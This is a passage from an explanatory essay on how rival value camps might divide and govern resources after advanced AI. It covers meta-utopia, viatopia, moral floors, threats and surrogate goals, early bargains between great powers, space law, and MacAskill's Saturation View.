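Camps could also live apart under a few common rules, as Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for everyone. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his proposal as a meta-utopia, in which many utopias are possible. People form communities around their own ideals, and nobody may impose an ideal on anyone else. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the state's job is to stop communities attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave.

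In *The framework for utopia*, Bader explains the more abstract model behind the proposal. Each person can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and every inhabitant can stay or imagine another world. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Because people have different ideals, there can be many stable worlds, each the best possible for those who live there.

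Bader points out two differences between possible worlds and the real communities that take their place. Moving between communities is costly, so people may stay in one that they don't think is best. Real communities also affect one another, while possible worlds are isolated. Bader treats the second difference as a problem of coercion, which a state might prevent. But a camp with a high *d* has a complaint even when nobody coerces anyone. The model includes only people's preferences about which world to live in, not what they think of the worlds they don't live in.

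The blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He imagines a global body, UniGov, and many small nations with different ways of life. As Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes it, UniGov's only task is to make sure that every society lets its members leave. This right to leave answers some objections from outsiders, since a society that treats people badly will tend to lose them. It doesn't help those who cannot use it, such as animals, small children, or a mind designed to want to stay. It would also lapse over cosmic distances, because the expansion of space will eventually carry most galaxies out of one another's reach.

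*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines a further dilemma about borders in a world with advanced AI. If borders are too open, one expansionist culture could take over all the others. If they are closed, good and bad societies both persist, and nobody can leave a bad one or reform it from outside. Ramsahoye hopes for borders open enough for people and ideas to move but protected enough to prevent a takeover. Closed borders are bad for a camp with a high *d*, because they protect its own society but stop it from influencing the others.

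Goldstein and Salib imagine many levels of government, with weaker rules at the levels that cover more territory. A planet might forbid a great deal, while the largest federation would require only what is needed for peaceful relations. This suits people who care less about what happens farther away. It doesn't suit people who care equally about suffering everywhere, because they need the strongest rule at the widest level, where this arrangement has its weakest rules.

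### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes leaving more of these questions open. He calls his goal "viatopia", a stage from which society would have a good chance of reaching one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. More exactly, it is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

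Whether a division meets this test depends partly on whether a camp cares what others do with their shares. Suppose a linear camp's best feasible outcome is to have everything. If the camp cares only about its own share, a guarantee of half just passes the test by its standards. With *d* = 0.1, the same guarantee is worth only 45% of the best outcome and fails.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to gain from trade, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time. He thinks Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago can both be read as proposals for viatopia. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares the aim to that of the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process of deliberation, with room for experiment, rather than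 a particular result.

For two camps that abhor each other's plans, the main attraction of viatopia is that it gives them time to learn more. One might learn that the minds it worried about do not suffer, or the other might learn that they do, and either discovery would change *d*. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. This is a serious problem here because camps that abhor each other's plans will probably also disagree about what a fair debate looks like. Another commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. Goldstein and Salib call viatopia "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

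### A floor for every camp

A floor is a set of rules that binds every camp, whatever it wants to do with its share. Nozick later defended a minimal floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought societies should enforce only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights (rights against interference).

Camps can gain a lot from a floor without compensating one another. Suppose again that two linear camps hold half each, and that each has a favourite use with *d* = 3 for the other and a harmless alternative that is 95% as good. If both pursue their favourites, each gets −100%. If a common floor forbids both favourites, each gets 47.5%.

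How much each camp loses depends on how much the rules forbid. Suppose each of a hundred camps adds one ban to the floor. If each ban removes 0.1% of the remaining value of every other camp's share, each camp keeps about 91% of the original value. If each ban removes 5%, each camp keeps only 0.6%. A workable floor therefore has to permit most of what people dislike about each other's plans.

A majority could also forbid the thing a minority values most. Forethought gives the example that most rich countries criminalize distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most people don't value these drugs highly, but a minority does, and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A similar ban in the future could lose much more value, since the best use of resources may be far better than any other.

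Suppose a hedonist minority holds 30% of resources, and a majority with 70% slightly dislikes the intense experiences the hedonists want, with *d* = 0.01. Banning those experiences raises the majority's value by 0.3 percentage points. If the best experiences still permitted are only 1% as good, the hedonists' value falls from 30% to 0.3%. The ban would win a majority vote, but in a bargain the hedonists could have secured permission by giving the majority about 0.3% of all resources.

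Goldstein and Salib rely on rights to protect minorities from being swamped in this way. But a camp that wanted to torture its creations could also claim a right to use its share as it likes, so somebody has to decide which practices the floor forbids and which ones rights protect. Alexander sums up the usual liberal answer as permission to do anything that harms nobody. This would protect the hedonists from the majority's distaste, but it doesn't help when camps disagree about what counts as harm, as they might with a digital mind that enjoys its servitude.

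### Threats

A camp that cares what others do with their shares is also vulnerable to extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources for uses that he thinks are worthless. An ordinary trade leaves both parties glad that the other exists, but after a threat Bob thinks the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in. A camp can make such a threat believable by binding itself to carry it out or by changing its own values so that it really wants the thing the other camp hates.

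A threat to use a small share of resources can extract a much larger share. Suppose Alice threatens to use 1% of all resources for something Bob hates, with *d* = 10. If Bob's values are linear, he would give up almost 10% of all resources to prevent this, because it would be as bad for him as losing 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

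Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values or stop producing it. Forethought finds this less worrying because she can usually put more pressure on him for the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm. It also thinks blackmail could persist even if there are moral truths to discover, since many people might not act on them.

The worst losses come when a threat fails and the threatening party carries it out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes one way this could happen. Two AI systems are bargaining over a resource, and before either can check what the other has done, each binds a successor to demand 60%. The demands are incompatible, and neither successor can back down.

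Forethought shows how much damage a few executed threats could do. Suppose they use up 1% of all resources, and the other 99% goes to the best possible uses. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future loses 2% of its possible value, half from the lost goods and half from the harm. If harms weigh a hundred times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so the future is worse than nothing. Harms might weigh more because of a person's moral view, or because some harms take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them.

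### How different views fare

Forethought asks on which moral views the future could still be mostly great, meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one, if a small but meaningful fraction of resources were used to carry out threats. The answer depends on whether value has an upper limit, how heavily harms weigh, and how the view combines harms with goods. A view that counts them jointly subtracts harms from goods and applies the limit to the result. A view that counts them separately applies the limit to the goods alone and then subtracts the harms, so once the goods are near their limit, producing more cannot make up for a harm.

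The last column of the table gives an invented example with 100 units of resources. A camp uses ten units for what it values, one unit is used to carry out threats that produce what the camp hates, and the camp is indifferent to the other 89. For a satiable camp, meaning one for which value has an upper limit, *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 0.01).

| View | Mostly-great future, according to Forethought | Value in the example |
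|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, counted jointly, equal weight | Likely | 99.9% |
| Upper limit, counted jointly, harms weigh 100 times as much | Unlikely | Below zero |
| Upper limit, counted separately, equal limit on harms | Unlikely, at most about zero | About 1% |
| Upper limit, counted separately, no limit on harms | Unlikely, probably below zero | Far below zero |
| No upper limit, equal weight | Uncertain | 9% |
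| No upper limit, harms weigh 100 times as much | Unlikely | −90% |

The camp in the third row is easy to satisfy and, for the same reason, easy to hurt. Ten units bring its goods to 99.9% of their limit, and a single unit brings the harms to 99% of theirs. Its loss stays below ten percentage points only if less than about one part in 90,000 of all resources goes to carrying out threats. Such a camp has little reason to bargain for more than a modest share, but a very strong reason to bargain for protection from threats.

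In the fifth row, threats do little damage, and the value is low because the camp has only a tenth of the resources. The camp could do better if other camps' uses also scored well by its standards, but Forethought thinks this is unlikely among linear views. If nobody could carry out threats, compromise would produce a mostly-great future on every view except linear ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats is worth a great deal of effort.

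The analysis shows how sensitive different views are to executed threats, but not how common such threats would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into the subject. They add that little public writing about it exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

### Proposals against threats

The most direct remedy is to outlaw threats, and legal systems already forbid extortion and blackmail. Forethought points out that current laws do not rule out every threat that would destroy value, which suggests the line is hard to draw. A camp might keep animals in cruel conditions because it likes cheap meat or because it expects someone to pay it to stop, and the farms could look the same in both cases. Camps that expect to gain from threats would also have reason to oppose such a law. A ban on the worst practices would remove some of the most powerful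 threats, but it could not cover everything that some camp hates.

A camp could instead adopt a policy of never giving in, so that threatening it would be pointless. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk), a contributor objects that a threatener might commit itself to a threat before it learns of the policy, believing its victim will give in. The policy then guarantees that the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* adds that threateners may punish those who adopt a policy that makes threats less profitable.

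Baumann's alternative is to give threateners something harmless to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017. An agent that cares about survival adds a surrogate goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If it cares enough about this, anyone who wants to extort money from it can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill it. If the agent refuses to pay, the threatener makes a useless sphere and the agent survives.

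If a camp weighs harms a hundred times as heavily as goods, and 1% of all resources goes to executed threats, then by the camp's original values the future is worth −1% when those threats produce suffering and 99% when they produce platinum spheres. Surrogate goals do not prevent extortion, because the camp may still hand over resources to stop the spheres from being made.

Baumann sets several conditions for the idea to work:

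- The surrogate goal must not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it, so the sphere should be something that hardly ever occurs.
- One act must not threaten both goals at once. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for survival, because a death threat targets both.
- The threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the new goal.
- Threats should be neither more nor less attractive than before, because easier threats invite extortion and harder ones may invite punishment.

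The last condition is hard to meet because, for example, the price of platinum could change. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. If the agent cares equally about both goals, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. To provide one, the agent could be slightly less willing to give in to threats against its original goal. But if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the agent would then respond worse to real threats. An advantage of surrogate goals is that nobody has to judge who would have won the original dispute.

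Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would originally have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate such improvements with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. Each might expect the other to swerve, so they may never agree on a fair compromise. Instead, they write their moves on paper and commit in advance to outcomes that depend on what they wrote.

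| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the paper game is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same and the players should write down the moves they would have made in the original game. No payoff is lower than before, so both can accept the paper game without agreeing about who would have swerved. The extra value comes from a third move available to the second player, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this move alone, because swerving always gives them more. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", they use the third move, and the first player then gives 3 of the 8 to the second.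 If both write "dare", they carry out the disaster with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider, such improvements exist in nearly every game, except when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Camps that owned the whole universe between them might not find an outsider to sign with.

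By the same reasoning, agents could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni describes agents that bargain exactly as they otherwise would and use the simulation only if talks fail. Less destructive conflict could encourage tougher demands, as insurance can encourage carelessness. An agent may therefore refuse to take part unless the other side would make the same demands whether or not the agent took part. Agents might also insist on different improvements over war, which would recreate the original dispute.

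*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. As DiGiovanni describes the result, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The two AI systems that each demanded 60% would therefore get at least 40% each instead of fighting. The proof assumes that agents choose their commitments independently and can check how the others would have responded to different ones, and DiGiovanni wants to know how far those assumptions can be relaxed. He also thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

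## Agreeing on a division early, and keeping it

Once rivals know which of them will hold power, the winner has little reason to share future resources, just as an insurer has little reason to cover a house that lightning has already struck. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) therefore considers agreements that people could make only before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, or early in one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can.) Such agreements conflict with the common view that people should put off permanent decisions until they know more and have had time to reflect.

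### Two powers at even odds

In the main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they reach no agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it can take almost everything. The winner will then have 10,000 units and the loser one. Both powers think they are equally likely to win.

Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that *x* units are worth log₁₀ *x*. Winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split gives each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both would prefer any division that gave each more than 100 units to the gamble, so they have 9,800 units to bargain over, which Forethought calls the surplus.

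If the US has a chance *p* of winning, its gamble is worth 10⁴ᵖ units and China's is worth 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both. The US will accept an even split as long as 10⁴ᵖ is no more than 5,000, which means *p* is at most about 0.92. By the same reasoning, China will accept one as long as *p* is at least about 0.08.

The table shows how the bargain changes with the odds. The last column applies the Nash product, with the gamble as the disagreement point.

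| US odds of winning | Surplus, as a share of all resources | Smallest share the US would accept | US share under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1% | 50% |
| 70% | 94% | 6% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 88% |
| 95% | 37% | 63% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% | 98% |

Under this rule, each power's share almost equals its odds of winning. With logarithmic value, the implied weights equal the shares, because a weighted sum of two logarithms is largest when each side's share matches its weight. The agreement therefore weights each power's values by its chance of winning a contest for power. A larger population or better values would increase a power's weight only by improving its odds. Countries and digital minds with no chance of winning have no weight unless one of the two powers cares about them.

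The example depends on both powers having diminishing returns. Two linear powers, like two linear camps tossing a coin, would have no surplus unless the contest itself destroyed something. With one linear and one logarithmic power, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900 units.

The powers must also roughly agree about the odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 90% chance, each will demand at least 3,981 units, and a deal is still possible. If each thinks it has a 95% chance, each will demand at least 6,310, and there are not enough units for both. A deal is always possible if neither power puts its own odds above about 92%.

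A bigger prize would strengthen the case for agreeing early. If the winner got 10²⁰ units instead of 10,000, the gamble at even odds would be worth only 10¹⁰ units, and each power would accept an even split until its own chance of winning passed 98.5%.

### What waiting costs

On average, the surplus will shrink as the powers learn more, whatever the odds are now. Neither power can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have changed its estimate. But the surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even by the same amount. Suppose the US has an 80% chance, which makes the surplus 84% of all resources, and a year of further AI development will move its chance to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 9% or 97%, for an average of 53%.

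The stronger power may still want to wait. Suppose any deal gives each side what its gamble is worth plus half the surplus. If they agree today, the US gets about 5,790 units and China 4,210. If they wait a year, the US will get about 9,560 or 5,120 units, which it values as much as 7,000 for certain. China will get about 440 or 4,880, which it values as much as 1,470 for certain. China can therefore offer the US 7,300 units today and keep 2,700, which both prefer to waiting. Forethought uses the Coase theorem to make the general point that the weaker side can give the stronger side part of the surplus that waiting would destroy, in return for agreeing now.

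Forethought also gives reasons for other people to want such a deal. A single autocrat could impose their values on everyone and leave no one anywhere else to go, while even two rival systems would allow comparison, competition and moral trade. This is a good argument for having two powers rather than one, but it does not show that a division between two governments would represent the range of values people hold.

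The paper also compares early deals to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, an idea it takes from Harsanyi and Rawls. People there choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they have no reason to favour any position. The comparison works best when the odds are even. A power with a 90% chance of winning already knows a lot about its future position, and the table shows that it would use this to get better terms.

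### Deals about total wealth and moral truth

Other early deals depend on uncertainty about how much there will be to divide. Forethought describes two people who have an equal chance of ending up with 100 units each or 10 each. One has linear values, and the other has logarithmic values and is therefore more cautious. The cautious person agrees to pay the linear person 30 units if they are both rich, and to receive 8 if they are both poor. This raises the linear person's average holding from 55 units to 66. For the cautious person, the original gamble was worth as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the agreement raises this to 35.5.

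Both gain, although the cautious person's average holding falls from 55 to 44. Insurance like this would give linear value systems more resources in the futures with the most to divide. In the example, the linear person owns 65% of everything if the two become rich.

People could also make trades that depend on which moral view proves correct. In another of Forethought's examples, there is a 10% chance that the correct view is totalism, on which more well-being is always better. Ava thinks resources would do a hundred times as much good in that case. Ben has no strong moral view and values resources equally either way. Without a trade, each will have 50 units whichever view is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism proves correct, and she agrees to give him six of hers if it doesn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while Ava's expected moral impact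 rises from 545 to about 1,040.

Ava can at most double her holdings this way, because Ben has only as much as she does. In a large market of people who do not share her concern, she could sell everything she would have if totalism were wrong. This would multiply her impact by *m*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that totalism is right and *m* is how many times more she thinks resources would matter if it is. With *q* at 10% and *m* at 100, the multiplier is about 9. Even if *m* were 10¹⁰⁰, the multiplier could not exceed 10. The view's probability limits the gain however high the stakes, so trade does not give an unlikely view control of everything.

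The parties need a way to decide whether the view has proved correct. Forethought suggests that they choose an AI model as arbiter, agree in advance on the date and the wording of the question, and test the model for fairness and rigour. If there is a correct moral view and the arbiter can identify it, these deals would shift resources toward people who act on it. But the choice of model and wording could decide the outcome, and people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which model reasons well. A systematically biased arbiter would shift resources toward the same mistaken view in every contract that relied on it.

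### How anyone would come to own a star

Private deals depend on how future resources become someone's property. Forethought considers three possibilities.

- **Auction.** Someone with twice as much money can buy twice as many stars, so people can bet with money they already have and leave it in escrow. Governments have sold new kinds of property this way before. People first treated the idea of auctioning the radio spectrum as a joke, but the first US auction raised more than $600 million.
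- **Distribution.** A government might give every citizen an equal, tradeable claim on the stars. If these claims made up 99.9% of all wealth, a person of average means who bet everything they owned beforehand would be staking only about a thousandth of what they later had. Larger deals would have to commit income that does not yet exist, and common-law courts generally do not enforce such promises.
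- **No trade.** Resources might belong to the public, or owners might have no right to sell them. People could then trade only influence over how the public used them. Selling votes is illegal in most democracies, but Forethought guesses that vote swaps conditional on later events would be legal, as ordinary swaps are in the US.

Current law does not assign stars or galaxies to anyone. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Salter (2026) argues in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that a purely private settlement fits this rule more easily than a government one, because a private community does not extend any state's sovereignty. The treaty still requires a state to authorize and supervise what private groups do in space.

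The law is more permissive about resources that someone has extracted. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, American citizens may own, use and sell the space resources they recover commercially, as long as they respect US international obligations. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. In a 2020 executive order, the US also stated that it does not view space as a global commons and rejected the Moon Agreement, which few countries have ratified. According to SRI (2025), in a submission supporting commercial use, the Moon Agreement bans ownership only of natural resources "in place", which leaves open who owns them after extraction.

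This distinction does not fit stars well. A company that collected a star's light might claim to own the energy, while the star stayed in place and belonged to nobody. The boundary is unclear even on the Moon. An article in The Space Review points out that the American definition of a space resource covers any non-living resource in place, which seems to include land.

International rules are moving in the same direction but are not binding. New Space Economy reports that the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The Accords had 70 signatories by August 2026, but Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that they neither amend the treaty nor create a body to enforce it. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee,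 65th session*, in April 2026, the chair of a working group on space resources said it aimed to reach consensus on a set of principles by 2027. Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) explains that the latest draft, from September, is also non-binding and still open to negotiation. On 3 November, President Trump proclaimed the solar system and everything beyond it open to a permanent American presence. Smith's *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026) notes that the proclamation provides no direction or funding.

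A right to keep whatever one extracts, without limit, would in practice favour whoever arrived first with the most machines. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* raises this concern about lunar bases and proposes that people agree on rules before the first arrivals can set them.

### Keeping the agreement

Two great powers cannot take each other to court. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, compares their position to the puzzle of why states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have shared, so that there is almost always a settlement both would prefer. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain that states fight anyway because they hide or misrepresent what they know and cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement. A declining state may attack while it still can, because a rising one cannot guarantee how it will behave once it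 is stronger.

In the two-power example, an even split is worth 3.7 to each power. If one of them later has a chance *w* of winning a new contest, breaking the agreement is worth 4*w* to it, so it gains by breaking the agreement only when *w* is above about 0.92. An even split could therefore survive a considerable shift in power without enforcement, and enforcement matters most when one side pulls far ahead. A power with linear values, however, would break the agreement once its odds were slightly better than even.

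Forethought discusses several ways to prevent or survive this. For example, the two powers could agree to grow at the same rate, with each retaliating against small violations by the other. This works if they can observe each other's strength, if neither can win with a single violation, and if both care enough about the future. Nuclear treaties such as SALT and START similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides remained vulnerable. However, one of the two powers might still secretly build up the technology it needs to break away.

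The two sides could also agree for only 20 years and then renegotiate. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources were. Short agreements limit the damage from a mistake, but they provide much less insurance against losing. If the US had a 99% chance of winning by the time the agreement expired, it would demand at least 91% of everything. Each side would also have a reason to race for a stronger position before the talks.

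Advanced AI might let states bind themselves in ways that are impossible today. Each power could authorize an AI system to retaliate proportionately against violations, even when retaliation no longer served that power's interests. Each could also install a system that would damage its own side if its leaders broke the agreement. Each power would need to verify that the other's system worked as described, which may be as hard as observing a secret weapons programme. If such a system mistook an accident for a violation, it would carry out the kind of threat that makes conflict destructive.

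The most ambitious proposal is for the powers to build an enforcer together, such as a military force controlled by AI systems that both helped design. A human-run world police force strong enough to enforce the agreement would be an obvious target for capture. Forethought thinks an AI-run force could in principle be tamper-proof and easier to verify. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* makes a similar proposal because states that cannot tell when a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage have an incentive to strike first.

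*Freeing Thucydides* is fairly optimistic about a joint enforcer but admits that inspecting an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not by itself show how it will act. One side could also sabotage a jointly trained system. The post replies that AIs might inspect one another and hold weights in joint custody, and that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the agreement to war. This shows that imperfect verification could be enough, but it does not answer a commenter's objection that, as the stakes rise, fear of losing might start the war before anyone had built the enforcer.

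If the enforcer did work, it might make the terms permanent, since an AI enforcer would not die and would have no outside rivals. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, because parties that accept the terms would rather remove military power from contention forever than risk a later challenge. But if the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide everything among themselves.

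A smaller promise would be easier to keep. Suppose the two powers agree to split only 10% of the 10,000 units equally and let the winner take the rest, so the winner gets 9,500 units and the loser 500. At even odds, each power values this agreement as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units or so, compared with 100 for the original gamble. On the logarithmic scale, the agreement provides nearly four fifths of the gain from an even split. The winner would also have little reason to cheat, since taking the loser's 500 units would add only 0.02 to a value of nearly 4, whereas taking the other half of an even split would add 0.3.

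### Regret and guardrails

A loser's regret is not by itself an objection to betting. Forethought worries more about people who later realize that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time. Someone might sell a claim on distant galaxies because they cannot imagine using one, then think of many uses after becoming rich. This mistake may be common, since people who seem satiable at today's level of wealth could turn out to have nearly linear values. In the insurance example, the cautious person would discover that they had given up a fifth of what they expected to own.

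Such mistakes may be impossible to reverse. If AI does most of the work, people will not be able to earn back what they have signed away by working. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. An equal distribution of star credits could end the same way.

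Stronger parties may also break their word. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, points out that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements. This objection is strongest for the deal between great powers, which Forethought considers the most promising of the early deals but also the hardest to achieve. A broken deal might still leave the weaker power no worse off than if there had been no deal, unless that power had disarmed or given something else up in return.

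Forethought proposes several guardrails for private deals. A test could admit only people who show that they understand what they are signing, though people disagree about how strict such tests should be even for euthanasia or elective surgery. A strict test would also exclude some people who could benefit from insurance. Limits on the resources people win could prevent their use for weapons or serious harm to others.

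Another option is to cap how much anyone can stake, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. How much people lose under a cap depends on how value grows with resources. With a 10% cap, Ava could buy only five of Ben's units, and her gain would shrink to a tenth of what it was. But the two cautious powers kept most of their gain when they shared only a tenth of the total. A cap would therefore mostly limit linear value systems, while allowing people with diminishing returns to protect themselves against losing everything.

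Courts or AI judges could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, and the parties could agree in advance to give a future AI model this power. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. A broader rule would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, and everyone who lost a bet would have a reason to claim bad reasoning. Between great powers, the rule would give the side that came out ahead an excuse to reopen the agreement just when the other side most needed it to hold.

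## Whether a division avoids weighing the goods

Rival camps can agree by treaty on each camp's share without anyone saying how much the goods in one galaxy are worth compared with those in another. But a single planner who values several goods has to compare their worth, because any galaxy she uses for one good is unavailable for the others.

### Mixing goods within one outlook

Suppose a planner has 100 units of resources and values knowledge, friendship and beauty, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. To score a plan, she applies some function to the units devoted to each good, multiplies each result by the good's weight and adds them up. If each good has diminishing value, the best plan is the one where the last unit devoted to each good adds the same value, because otherwise she could improve the plan by moving a unit to a good where it would add more. The table shows the best plan for several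 functions of *x*, the units devoted to a good.

| Value of *x* units, before weighting | Knowledge (weight 3) | Friendship (weight 2) | Beauty (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *x* | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| √*x* | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| *x*^0.9 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.002 |
| *x* | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, yet beauty's share of the resources ranges from a sixth to nothing. On the logarithmic curve, each good's share is proportional to its weight. When the curve is almost straight, knowledge gets nearly everything, although its weight is only one and a half times friendship's.

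This planner has openly weighed the goods. Her harder problem is to explain why returns should diminish at all. If copies keep their full value, she can repeat one well-balanced life everywhere, and on her view total value grows in proportion to the number of copies.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill's Saturation View, published by Forethought, offers a reason why the value of copies would diminish. It starts from a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its well-being, at its own point and in a small area around it. A saturation function, which rises at first and then flattens toward a ceiling, converts intensity into illumination. A world's value is the total illumination from good experiences across the map, minus the total from bad ones.

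Near-duplicates add intensity where it is already high, so each one adds less value than the last. But a second copy of a blissful life still adds almost as much as the first, and the loss becomes noticeable only when there are a great many copies.

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for kinds of experience that can be very good, and the centre for experiences that are barely good. A very good experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and the cells that touch it, and an intensity of *x* gives an illumination of *x*/(*x* + 1). The table compares two ways of producing the same total well-being, one that puts everything into the most favourable kind of experience and one that spreads it evenly over the eight outer kinds.

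| Total well-being | Value with one kind | Value with eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 24 | 4.80 | 6.38 |
| 240 | 5.85 | 8.64 |
| Without limit | approaches 6 | approaches 9 |

In this example, 24 units of varied well-being are better than any amount of one kind. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, so a single kind of experience would cover only a tiny fraction of it.

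Here the planner gets variety by maximizing one total, without setting aside separate shares for awe and affection. But the plan still depends on weights, because each region of the map has a cap on how much value it can contribute. Suppose two regions are far apart, experiences in both cost the same, and one region's cap is four times the other's. With 100 units to spend and the saturation function above, the best plan puts 67 units in the region with the higher cap and 33 in the other. So whoever sets the caps and decides which experiences count as similar also determines the mix.

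MacAskill suggests treating the map, for now, as a mathematical structure chosen because it yields plausible judgements about value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the formula can then only return its author's intuitions. The same is true of many moral theories, which philosophers routinely adjust to fit considered judgements. But the problem is more serious if the map is supposed to settle a dispute. A hedonist could draw a map on which all pleasures are a single kind, and the view would then give no reason to vary them.

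### What variety is supposed to explain

MacAskill uses the name "Monoculture Problem" for the recommendation to copy one kind of life everywhere. Besides the arguments from long lives and replica sculptures, he asks readers to imagine a moment more wonderful than anything humans have yet experienced. This moment never happens, because another is very slightly better for the same resources and civilization repeats that one almost endlessly. He regards the first moment's absence as a tremendous loss.

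People who feel no such loss may still care that the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. The Saturation View avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences, however many there are, can cover only a small part of the map. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences, not whole lives. A life of great joys and great sorrows can be barely worth living overall and still contain the full range of experiences, so enough such lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. MacAskill does not find this version repugnant.

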